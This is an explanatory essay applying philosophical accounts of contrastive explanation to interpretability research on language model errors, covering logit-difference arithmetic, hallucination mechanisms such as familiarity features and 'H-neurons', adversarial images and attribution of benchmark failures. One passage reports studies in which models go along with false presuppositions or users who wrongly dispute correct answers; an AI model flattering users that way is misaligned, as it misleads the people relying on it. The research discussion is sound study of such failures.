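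Another of Lipton's examples resembles the case of a failing model. A god gives a driver a complete explanation of why her car is giving off thick black smoke. This may not help much, because many of the causes, such as fuel reaching the engine, are also causes of the car's normal running. Removing one of them might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would leave these causes out, and would be far more likely to identify what she has to fix. It works because she takes the car's ability to run for granted, and it would not tell her how an engine turns fuel into motion.

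A contrast does not always make explaining easier, because some foils require causes that a seemingly complete explanation leaves out. For example, someone explaining why the mercury in a thermometer rose might assume that the glass stayed intact. Their explanation would cover why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

Lipton regards foils like Jones as substitutes for a better comparison. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he did not fall ill, but since we can't observe such a world, we find someone similar. Neural network researchers have less need of a substitute, because activation patching lets them compare a run of a model with an altered copy of the same run. This is closer to Lipton's ideal experiment than a doctor could get, but it is not the same. Patching shows what would have happened later if something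 had been different earlier, whereas Lipton asks what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. There may be many changes that would have made the model say "Lyon", and finding one of them does not show that it is the one that matters.

### Contrastive questions about AI

Miller thinks contrastive questions are both an opportunity and a problem for people who build explainable AI systems. They are an opportunity because a developer can answer one without finding every cause of an output. He imagines a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it called something a beetle instead of a spider, the developer can say that the animal has six legs rather than eight, and leave out the wings and eyes. If the question is why one picture is a fly and another a beetle, the number of legs doesn't explain the difference, since both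 animals have six. The answer has to mention that flies in his simplified table have five eyes and beetles have two. The alternative in the question, called the foil, also shows the developer which part of the system the user has not understood.

Users often leave out the foil, so the system has to guess it or ask for it. Treating "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't help because, as Lipton showed, answering that question means giving all the causes of P. Miller adds that many AI researchers had tried to answer contrastive questions without giving contrastive explanations. They explained P and the foil Q separately and left the user to work out the difference, which loses most of the benefit.

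Miller's evidence concerns which explanations people want and find easy to understand. It does not show that the selected cause is the most important one inside the system. Miller himself says that having six legs is not enough to make something a beetle.

### The arithmetic of a contrast between two tokens

For a language model, one can calculate what a contrast leaves out. Call the vector at the last position, after the last layer and its normalization step, *h*. This is the model's final hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector *u* of the same length. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *u* and adds up the results, an operation written *h · u*. Subtracting one logit from another gives:

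*logit(Paris) − logit(Lyon) = h · (u(Paris) − u(Lyon))*

For a given pair of tokens, the difference between their logits depends only on how far *h* extends in the direction of the difference between their output vectors. We can divide this logit difference among the components that contributed to *h* if we keep the normalization fixed at its value in that run.

In this invented example, a model reads a passage about Lyon and then has to complete "The capital of France is". Four contributions make up each logit.

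| Contribution | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city is due | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The country is France | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The city should be a capital | 3 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Frequency in the passage | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Logit | 14 | 12.5 | +1.5 |

The logit for "Paris" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "Lyon", so the model gives "Paris" *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, times the probability. The whole difference comes from the capital contribution, which favours "Paris" by 2.5, and the frequency contribution, which favours "Lyon" by 1. The other 10 points in each logit reflect what kind of word comes next and which country the sentence is about. They cancel out, so an explanation of why the model produced "Paris" rather than "Lyon" can omit them.

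Lipton left open what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways and some of the differences work against each other. Here each difference has a size and a sign, so we can say that the capital contribution outweighed the frequency contribution by 1.5. But the rows are far tidier than they would be in a real model, where one head may contribute to several of them.

The same example can also produce an error. Suppose the passage mentions Lyon so often that its frequency contribution rises from 2 to 5. "Lyon" now has a logit of 15.5 and beats "Paris" by 1.5, because frequency added 4 more points to "Lyon" than to "Paris", outweighing the 2.5 points in favour of the capital. "It said 'Lyon' because the passage kept mentioning Lyon" is correct and sounds satisfying. But the same 10 points have cancelled out again, so this explanation is no more complete than the one for the right answer.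 Readers miss the rest less because they wanted to know only what went wrong.

A contribution that cancels in a contrast may still have been essential to the output. Suppose "Berlin" gets 6 points as a city, none for France, 3 as a capital and 1 for frequency, a total of 10. Removing the France contribution from the original example lowers "Paris" from 14 to 10, which ties it with "Berlin". The difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" is still 1.5, so someone who measured only that difference would conclude that the France contribution did nothing. In a real network, one component may also depend on another. The capital contribution probably favours "Paris" only because earlier layers have identified the country, so a full explanation of its 2.5 points has to include the country after all.

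*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies this kind of subtraction to the words of a prompt. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continued with "barking". Common attribution methods assign most of the credit to the last word, "from". That is reasonable, since "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", "dog" mattered most. When they compared it with "walking", "stop" mattered most, presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

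One of their methods removes an input word by setting its vector to zero, measures how much the score for "barking" falls, and subtracts the fall in the score for the foil. The result is the word's effect on the choice between the two. This requires rerunning the model for every word, so two other methods use gradients to estimate how much a small change to each word would alter the difference between the scores. In tests on grammatical sentences, the contrastive versions generally agreed better with the words linguists would consider decisive.

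### Foils for right answers

A foil helped to explain "barking" even though it was a good continuation. Many of the philosophers' examples are successes too. Lipton asks why Johnson rather than Christie won the race, and answers that Johnson took steroids, which explains the result if Christie did not. Khalifa, a philosopher who defends the contrastive view of explanation, points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry differs from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than biology. An excellent chemistry teacher might be the answer to the second question, but not to the first if she taught both Jane and John.

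The same difference may explain both a failure and a success. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Aizawa, 2025) discusses Lipton's use of a case from 1840s Vienna, in which the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis asked why far more women died of childbed fever in one maternity clinic than in another. Medical students who came straight from dissecting corpses worked in the first clinic, and midwives worked in the second. Contamination from the corpses explains the deaths in the first clinic, and its absence equally explains why more women survived in the second. We usually describe the difference as explaining the deaths because we take survival to be the normal outcome.

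A matched pair of model outputs works the same way. Stronger suppression of the "can't answer" features would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered one question and declined another, whichever response was right. An investigator who finds a single relevant difference between a wrong run and a right one has explained each relative to the other, even if her paper mentions only the failure.

Such a contrast doesn't explain the competence behind both candidates. To output either "Mary" or "John" rather than "store" or "because", GPT-2 small has to have learned that people give drinks to people and that English sentences mention them in certain places. This knowledge raises both logits, so the subtraction removes it. In the invented example, using "Berlin" as the foil would bring back the 4 points for France, because the capital and frequency contributions would cancel instead. One could then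 try a foil that isn't a city. Each new foil recovers some of what the previous one removed, but no single foil recovers everything and still gives a short explanation.

### Can a competence have a foil?

Perhaps the foil for a competence should be another model rather than another token. Miller describes a classification by van Bouwel and Weber that includes contrasts between two objects, between the same object at two times, and between two properties of one object. Following this classification, we could ask why one model can complete the sentences while a weaker model cannot, or why a model can complete them now but could not at an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved partway through training).

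Lipton requires fact and foil to have largely similar histories, since otherwise there are too many differences to know where to begin. This rules out most comparisons between a weak model and a strong one. GPT-2 and a current commercial model differ in size, data and training methods, any of which might explain a difference in what they can do. Two models of the same design, one trained without some of the other's data, would make a much better pair. Even so, the comparison might show only that the missing data mattered, not what the stronger model had learned to do with it.

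An earlier checkpoint has a more similar history, because it is the same network with less training. Suppose that the invented model, halfway through training, already gave 6 points to cities and 4 to France, but nothing to capitals. "Lyon" would have won by 12 to 11. The capital contribution then explains why the finished model gets the question right when the earlier version did not. But this explanation again omits the 10 points that both versions share. We could compare the finished model with a checkpoint from before it had learned about France, and then with one from before it had learned to expect a city. Eventually we would reach the untrained network, which shares no relevant competence with the finished model, so the contrastive explanation would omit nothing and be as long as a complete one.

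In real training, a network may rearrange what it learned earlier while it learns something new, so we can't assume that the explanations from successive checkpoints add up.

Chance performance has a different problem. A model that picked one of the two names at random would pass Wang and colleagues' test half the time, so it makes sense to ask why GPT-2 small passed 99.3% of the time rather than 50%. The 50% baseline helps measure how much there is to explain, but it has no internal history in which to look for a missing cause. To apply the difference condition, an investigator would need an actual network that performs at chance. An untrained network would perform at chance but share too little with the finished model to narrow the search. An ablated copy of GPT-2 small would share nearly everything, which makes it probably the best foil available, although the backup heads show that a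 model can sometimes still succeed after a cause of its success is removed.

A competence can therefore have a foil, but the contrast shortens the explanation only by leaving out whatever the foil can already do. Van Bouwel and Weber might say this forces the question into the wrong form. They deny that every request for an explanation has an implicit foil. Some requests are about a plain fact, and the proper answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. They suggest that people ask about plain facts out of curiosity about how things fit together, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. "How does the model know what the capital of France is?" sounds more like a question asked out of curiosity.

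### "Training selected for it"

Another possible reply is that only failures need special explanation, because engineers trained the model to give right answers and we should expect it to do so.

Bas van Fraassen made a similar argument about science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Scientific realists had argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Van Fraassen replied that this success is unsurprising, because scientists discard competing theories that make bad predictions and keep the successful ones. He compared this with a Darwinian account of why mice run away from cats. Mice that did not run away have left no descendants, so we can explain the behavior without supposing that a mouse understands that the cat is its enemy.

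Lipton, one of the critics, imagined a club that admits only people with red hair in his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991). The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why Arthur, one of the members, has it. To explain that, we would need to know something about Arthur, such as his genes. Likewise, companies release only models with good test scores, which explains why the models on sale tend to do well, but not what in any one of them makes it answer "Paris".

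The analogy slightly understates what training does. Training changes one network millions of times, and each change starts from what the previous ones produced, whereas the analogy has it only admit or reject finished networks. Karen Neander defended natural selection against a similar complaint in the philosophy of biology. She argued that cumulative selection helps to explain how complex traits arise, because each step makes the next more likely. By the same reasoning, a network's training history helps to explain why it has the parameters it has, though not how they produce an answer.

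The club rule has a second weakness, which also applies to training. A theory that has survived because of its past predictions might still fail tomorrow, so selection on past results alone does not explain why such theories keep making correct new predictions. Van Fraassen replied that the surviving theories have latched on to actual regularities in nature. That may be true, but it is no longer an explanation by selection alone, and it leaves open which regularities they are. This question has practical consequences for language models. The model in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* was almost always right after one new wording and almost always wrong after another, yet "training selected for it" would have seemed an equally convincing reason to expect right answers after both.

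The difference condition helps show when the selectionist answer is a good one. If we ask why a trained network gets capitals right while an untrained copy does not, training is the cause that the foil lacks. If we ask why the model got France right and Illinois wrong, training is part of the history of both answers, so it doesn't explain the difference. People who say that success needs no explanation usually have the first contrast in mind. Those who find the selectionist answer empty are more likely to be thinking of something like the second, or to want to know the mechanism, which no foil can replace.

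### Should the same kinds of cause explain right and wrong answers?

Sociologists of science have argued over whether it is legitimate to explain only mistakes. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor objected to historians and philosophers who treated true or rational beliefs as needing no explanation, and looked for social or psychological causes only when scientists had gone wrong. He proposed that the sociology of knowledge should be impartial, explaining true and false beliefs, and successes and failures alike. It should also be symmetrical, using the same types of cause to explain both.

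Impartiality between right and wrong answers is hard to object to in the case of a neural network. Every output has causes inside the network, and its correctness isn't one of them, because the model has no access to the answer key when it produces the output. "It said 'Paris' because Paris is the capital of France" is at best short for a longer account, in which that fact influenced what people wrote, their writing influenced the training data, and the training data influenced the parameters.

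Symmetry is more contentious. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, replied to Bloor in 1981 that whether different beliefs have the same kinds of cause is a question for research, and that no principle can settle it in advance. He was mainly concerned with rational and irrational beliefs. Someone who examines the evidence before making up their mind goes through a different process from someone who doesn't, and Laudan saw no reason to expect one type of explanation to suit both.

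In its most general form, Bloor's principle is true of language models but uninformative, because the same parameters and the same kinds of arithmetic produce all their outputs. If it means that the same features and attention heads produce both right and wrong answers, it is a claim about a particular model that could easily be false, and Laudan's reply applies. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku may have retrieved "Basketball" from something it had learned specifically about Michael Jordan, but it seems to have guessed the paper it attributed to Karpathy based on his field.

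But the difference there would be between retrieving and guessing, not between right and wrong. Geoffrey Hinton did co-write the paper that the model named. If the question had been about him, the same kind of guess would have been marked correct, along with "Basketball", even though it came from the mechanism that produced the mistake about Karpathy.

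## How well have particular failures been explained?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, it hallucinated, meaning it made a plausible but false statement. Researchers have proposed explanations for hallucinations, image classifiers' mistakes on subtly altered pictures, and, more recently, ordinary errors on benchmarks, which are standard tests of model ability. An explanation is more convincing if researchers have changed the supposed cause and seen the error change too. It is also more useful if it covers a large share of errors of that kind, but researchers check this much less often.

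### A default of not answering

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Karpathy error to features for familiar names, which suppress the default "can't answer" features. For comparison, they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, plays, and it correctly declined to answer.

The "can't answer" features stay active for Batkin's name, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Karpathy's name suppresses them, even though the model can't name one of his papers. The familiarity features activate wrongly here because they respond to the name rather than to whether the model has learned the fact the user asked for.

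The team weakened the familiarity features on the Karpathy question, and the model declined to answer. They also strengthened these features on the Batkin question, and the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. These features can therefore control whether the model answers, at least when an experimenter changes them by a large amount.

However, the account covers only a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including both right and wrong answers. They don't estimate how many of the model's hallucinations start with a familiar name. Some may start in other ways, such as when a model accurately recalls a false statement from its training data.

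### Known and unknown names in open models

A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public parameters. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on only one group, and kept those that best separated the groups across all four types. One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

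To test what these features do, the team asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown things while adding one feature at a time to its activations. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly every question. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Changing the parameters so that no part of the model could write the "unknown" feature reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

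Ferrando and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which carry facts from the end of a name to the end of the prompt, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention even when the name was known. The feature therefore affects the recall of facts as well as whether the model declines to answer, so it helps explain right answers too.

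This is good evidence that models other than Claude have something like a familiarity switch. But the added activity was about twice the size of the model's whole running vector at that point, so the experiment shows what the switch can do when forced, not how often it causes errors in ordinary use. The sorting rule also removed the hardest cases, because it dropped a film whenever the model got exactly one fact right about it. Partial knowledge of this kind seems to have caused the error about Karpathy.

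In a separate test, the team excluded questions that the model declined and looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best feature in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model is active on text about undisclosed or unknown things. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The feature helps predict errors, but many wrong answers look no more uncertain than right ones.

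### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers that were linked to hallucinations. They sampled ten answers to each question in a trivia set and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, without ever declining. They measured each neuron's contribution relative to the whole output of its layer while the model was writing the key words of its answer. They trained a simple classifier to detect false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, are the "H-neurons".

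The team tested the classifier on new questions, with one answer to each, and compared it with a classifier built from the same number of random neurons. The trivia test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. Another test used questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
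|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

In every model, H-neurons predicted hallucinations on trivia questions more accurately than random neurons did, by at least 14 points, and they also did better on biomedical questions. Their predictions were still wrong for between 16% and 30% of the trivia answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, they were less accurate than random neurons on questions about invented things, so whatever they detect in trivia answers doesn't extend to every kind of hallucination.

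To test whether the neurons cause errors or only predict them, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models went along with something they should have rejected, such as a question that presupposes cats have feathers, or a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. Stronger activity generally made the models more compliant, though not steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, agreement with mistaken users rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote a general tendency to satisfy the user, and that inventing facts is one form of this tendency.

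That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The researchers chose neurons that predicted wrong answers to trivia questions, but most of their causal tests concerned other behaviour. They also concede that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked. Given a random pair of right and wrong answers, the detector for Gemma 3 4B ranked them correctly 97% of the time on biomedical questions, 81% on trivia and 63% on questions people had typed into a search engine.

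But silencing the neurons did not make the models more accurate. Silencing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In the medical model, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues count this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, and the differences are statistically significant. But if these neurons were causing false answers, one would expect silencing them to raise accuracy, or at least not lower it.

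The result doesn't refute the original claim either. The team scored refusals as wrong answers, so a model that stopped guessing and admitted ignorance would have gained no points, and would have lost points for any guesses that happened to be right. They also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which may have included some that are more active on right answers, whereas Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with positive weights. Counting false answers separately from refusals would have tested both claims better.

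The choice of neurons is also somewhat arbitrary. The procedure selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across the three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with that of at least one neuron it had not selected. No neuron appeared in all three selections, but the classifiers still worked better than chance on each other's questions. This suggests that many neurons carry the signal and that the procedure picks only a few of them. The evidence therefore mostly supports the claim that these neurons help to predict hallucinations, not the much stronger claim that they cause them.

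### Explaining hallucination without looking inside

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give one of the most general explanations of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, without referring to features or neurons. They start from the observation that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. If the training data give a model no way to recognize a person's birthday among 365 possible dates, the model can't reliably produce it.

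They make this precise by using a language model as a classifier. Suppose there are *V* valid outputs and *E* plausible but erroneous ones. The classifier calls an output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. They test it on a mixture of half valid outputs, drawn from the training distribution, and half errors, drawn at random. They then prove that

*rate of errors the model generates ≥ 2 × rate at which the classifier is wrong − V/E − δ*

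The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to outputs it rates above the threshold and the probability of those outputs in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* should be small after the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

A model that has to state one person's birthday, and has learned nothing about it, might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Because 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364, the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, and right about the rest, so it is wrong half the time. No date passes the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The formula then gives the model a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%.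 The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

Such a model could avoid errors by always saying it doesn't know, but then it would imitate its training text poorly. For facts that follow no pattern, the theory predicts that a model's hallucination rate will be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

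Later training could teach the model to decline these questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

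This explanation covers far more cases than the neuron studies do, because the proof does not depend on a model being a transformer or on its predicting one word at a time. It also covers successes, such as why models seldom misspell words, since spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns that a model can learn. It can't explain a single output, because it gives a minimum error rate for a whole class of facts without identifying which of them a model will get wrong. The remedy it suggests is to change how benchmarks award points, which doesn't require looking inside a model.

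The statistical and mechanistic accounts are compatible. If training rewards guessing, a model may well develop a switch that lets it guess too readily. Gao and colleagues found that the neurons they identified already predicted false answers before the models learned to follow instructions, which suggests that part of the mechanism forms during the first stage of training. But the Kalai argument would also hold for a network without such neurons, so it can't be evidence for them.

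### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors result from how the classifier recognizes ordinary pictures, rather than being a separate glitch.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered training pictures so that a classifier mistook them for something else, then relabelled each picture with the mistaken category. A dog that the classifier now called a cat was labelled a cat, although to a person it still looked like a dog. A new classifier trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures did far better than chance on unaltered ones. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to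 identify cats in normal photographs, even though people can't see them.

If so, the classifier gets an altered picture wrong by relying on the same patterns that help it get other pictures right. Explaining the error would also explain part of the success. The experiment changed the training data, and it showed that such patterns exist without identifying which parts of the network use them.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new classifier learned almost nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so at least some of these errors do look like glitches. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the hidden patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image, so the patterns may be predictive mainly for networks that learn from labelled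 pictures. Neither result shows what share of a given classifier's adversarial errors fits the 2019 explanation.

### Errors on ordinary benchmarks

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with 926 failures that occurred on four common benchmarks, rather than failures that researchers set out to produce, as with invented names and altered images. They used small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, mostly the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

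One method divides the difference between two tokens' logits among the words of the prompt and the model's internal states, so the researchers first had to reduce each failure to a choice between two tokens. The wrong token is the earliest one at which the output leaves a correct path. Four larger language models each proposed a candidate for this token, and people then checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. If candidates up to three tokens apart count as agreeing, at least two models agreed in over 86% of cases on the three benchmarks for which the paper gives figures.

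The foil had to be a token that would have put the output back on a correct path. The researchers took the highest-ranked suitable token from the model's top ten candidates. If there was none, they took one from a larger Qwen3 model's top ten, and if that also failed, they chose one themselves. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which made the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

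Most failures did not qualify.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Share that qualified | Share with no usable foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

These percentages amount to about 196 failures, or 21% of the total. On IFEval, GAIA2 and MATH, the most common obstacle was that no single replacement token would have corrected the output. On EvalPlus, it was the difficulty of deciding where the code first went wrong, which ruled out 43.3% of the failures. Other failures were ruled out because the output never ended or the preference for the wrong token was too weak.

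Even 21% may be too high. According to an appendix, "all" the qualifying cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus number 57, but the percentages imply about 145. If 57 is right, only 9% of the failures on those three benchmarks qualified.

### The forbidden comma

In one qualifying case, a user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then adds a comma. The researchers compared the comma with a foil, "and", to find which words in the prompt had favoured each token.

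The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B, given the same text. Tan and colleagues classify the smaller model's error as giving too little weight to a relevant word.

Taken alone, this is close to saying that the model ignored the instruction, which anyone could see from the output. It does rule out some alternatives, such as the model registering the instruction but giving priority to the demand for Shakespearean style. The comparison with Qwen3-4B adds more because it points to a specific difference between a model that fails and one that succeeds, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model failed to connect "commas" with the punctuation mark.

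The explanation also depends on the method. A simpler attribution method gave most of the credit for the comma to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", so someone who had used only that method would have explained the comma quite differently.

### What the researchers found in the rest

Among the failures that qualified, too little weight on relevant words was the main pattern on all four benchmarks. Too much weight on irrelevant words was also common, especially in code and in the long GAIA2 tasks. In one coding problem, a function had to list the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*, regardless of which was larger. Qwen3-0.6B started counting from *a* instead of the smaller number. The attribution showed that an earlier "(a" in the prompt had made this error more likely, and the same text had much less influence on Qwen3-8B.

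When the words of the prompt gave no clue to the error, the researchers traced the logit difference through the layers. One prompt told the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", copied from the instructions, instead of a bracket. The influence of the bracket in the prompt overtook that of "First" at layer 16, but "First" moved ahead again over several later layers. This shows where the wrong token gained the lead, but it is still unclear why "First" gained so much in those layers.

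On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers judged that the words of the prompt were enough to explain most of the qualifying failures. Mathematical errors were much harder to explain, and many remained unexplained even after the researchers analysed the model's layers. Counts from an early round of labelling suggest that only 5 of 16 received an explanation, compared with 18 of 21 failures on IFEval. In one of the mathematical errors, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and had written "1.4". The next digit should have been 1, but it wrote 0. No word in the prompt explains this error, so an explanation would have to follow the calculation itself. Tan and colleagues suggest that this would mean tracing individual neurons.

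MATH therefore had the highest share of failures that qualified and the lowest share that the method could explain. A wrong digit is easy to locate and has an obvious foil, but this doesn't make the faulty arithmetic easier to understand, because a clear contrast helps only if the method can describe the difference it isolates.

### When a larger model gets it right

Tan and colleagues also ran the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models on the smallest model's IFEval failures. Both larger models ranked the right token above the wrong one in most cases. As the models got larger, the words stating the instruction went from slightly favouring the wrong token, or having no effect, to counting against it. The contributions of the task description and the text already written also shifted towards the right token. Where a larger model still made the mistake, its attributions looked almost the same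 as the smallest model's.

Some of this is close to inevitable. The method divides up the logit difference, so when that difference shifts towards the right token, most of the attributions have to shift with it. The location of the change is more informative, since it suggests that the larger model avoided the comma at least partly because of the instruction, and not just for some unrelated reason such as a general preference for "and".

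Like the other matched pairs, this comparison explains the larger model's success as much as the smaller one's failure. The study also followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its later training and found the same gradual shift as the model learned to avoid its early mistakes. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training on example answers.

### How far to trust these explanations

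The researchers tested their attributions by masking the words that scored highest. In 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 tokens was always enough to stop the wrong token from being the model's first choice. With the simpler method, it took 3.7 tokens and worked 96.7% of the time. So the words they identified affect the error. But the model's new first choice was not necessarily correct, and they compared their method with other attribution methods rather than with masking words at random. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that reducing errors with an intervention does not show that it has found their only root cause, because the parts of a model interact.

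The labels also depended on human judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on whether a failure had been explained in 71% of the IFEval cases, but only about half of the MATH and EvalPlus ones. They agreed even less often on which pattern an explained failure showed, with a low of 39% on IFEval. After the discussion, agreement on a set of EvalPlus cases rose to 88% on whether the failure had been explained and 83% on the pattern. People can evidently learn to apply the labels consistently, but the labels still may not describe what happened in the model.

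All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and larger models may fail in other ways. The method also works only when a mistake begins at one token. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet handle errors that build up over several steps, which are probably common in long tasks like those in GAIA2. But the strict rule for foils may have excluded more cases than necessary. When the researchers tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same.

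### Chosen failures and unchosen ones

This study generally included only failures that changing a single token would have corrected. In many of these cases, the model was nearly able to succeed but produced one wrong token. The excluded failures probably include many in which the model lacked the ability altogether, so there may be no single mistake to explain.

The hallucination studies selected their cases in similar ways. Gao and colleagues trained their classifier only on questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, Ferrando and colleagues dropped the things that a model knew slightly, and Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts that illustrated a mechanism. These were sensible ways to get a clear signal, and they produced some convincing explanations, but of failures that researchers had picked because they looked explainable. When Tan and colleagues started from failures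 they had not selected in this way, about four in five dropped out before the analysis began, and the analysis could not explain some of the rest.

Nobody seems to have applied the same filter to right answers, which would mean looking for a token whose replacement would have made the answer wrong. Most right answers must contain several such tokens, so successes would probably qualify for a contrastive explanation more often than failures do.

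## Are failures localized while skills are distributed?

Most right answers depend on several steps, and a mistake at any one of them can spoil the result. If models work this way, failures would be localized, meaning that they depend on a few identifiable components, while skills would be distributed over many. Failures should then be easier to explain, because an investigator could find the one faulty part without having to describe every part and how they fit together, as explaining the skill would require.

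A trained network's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, so its parts don't wear out or break. A part can be faulty only in the sense that its output on a particular input doesn't help with the task. A part that "works 99% of the time" does its job on 99% of inputs.

### Twenty parts that all have to work

Suppose a skill needs 20 parts, each of which works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The model then succeeds on 81.8% of inputs (0.99^20) and fails on 18.2%. Exactly one part fails on 16.5% of inputs (20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19). So about 91% of the failures involve a single faulty part, though every success depends on all 20.

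Engineers call such parts "in series", like components on a single wire. The usual claim about failures and successes is correct here, but only because the parts are reliable. If each worked 90% of the time, the model would succeed on only 12% of inputs, and 31% of its failures would involve exactly one faulty part. When parts are in series, failures are therefore easiest to explain in a model that is already good at the task.

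### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a model has three independent routes to an answer, each works 90% of the time, and any one is enough. Engineers call this a parallel arrangement. The model fails only if all three routes fail, which happens on one in a thousand inputs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). An investigator has to explain what went wrong in all three routes to explain a failure, but needs only one working route to show how the model could reach the right answer.

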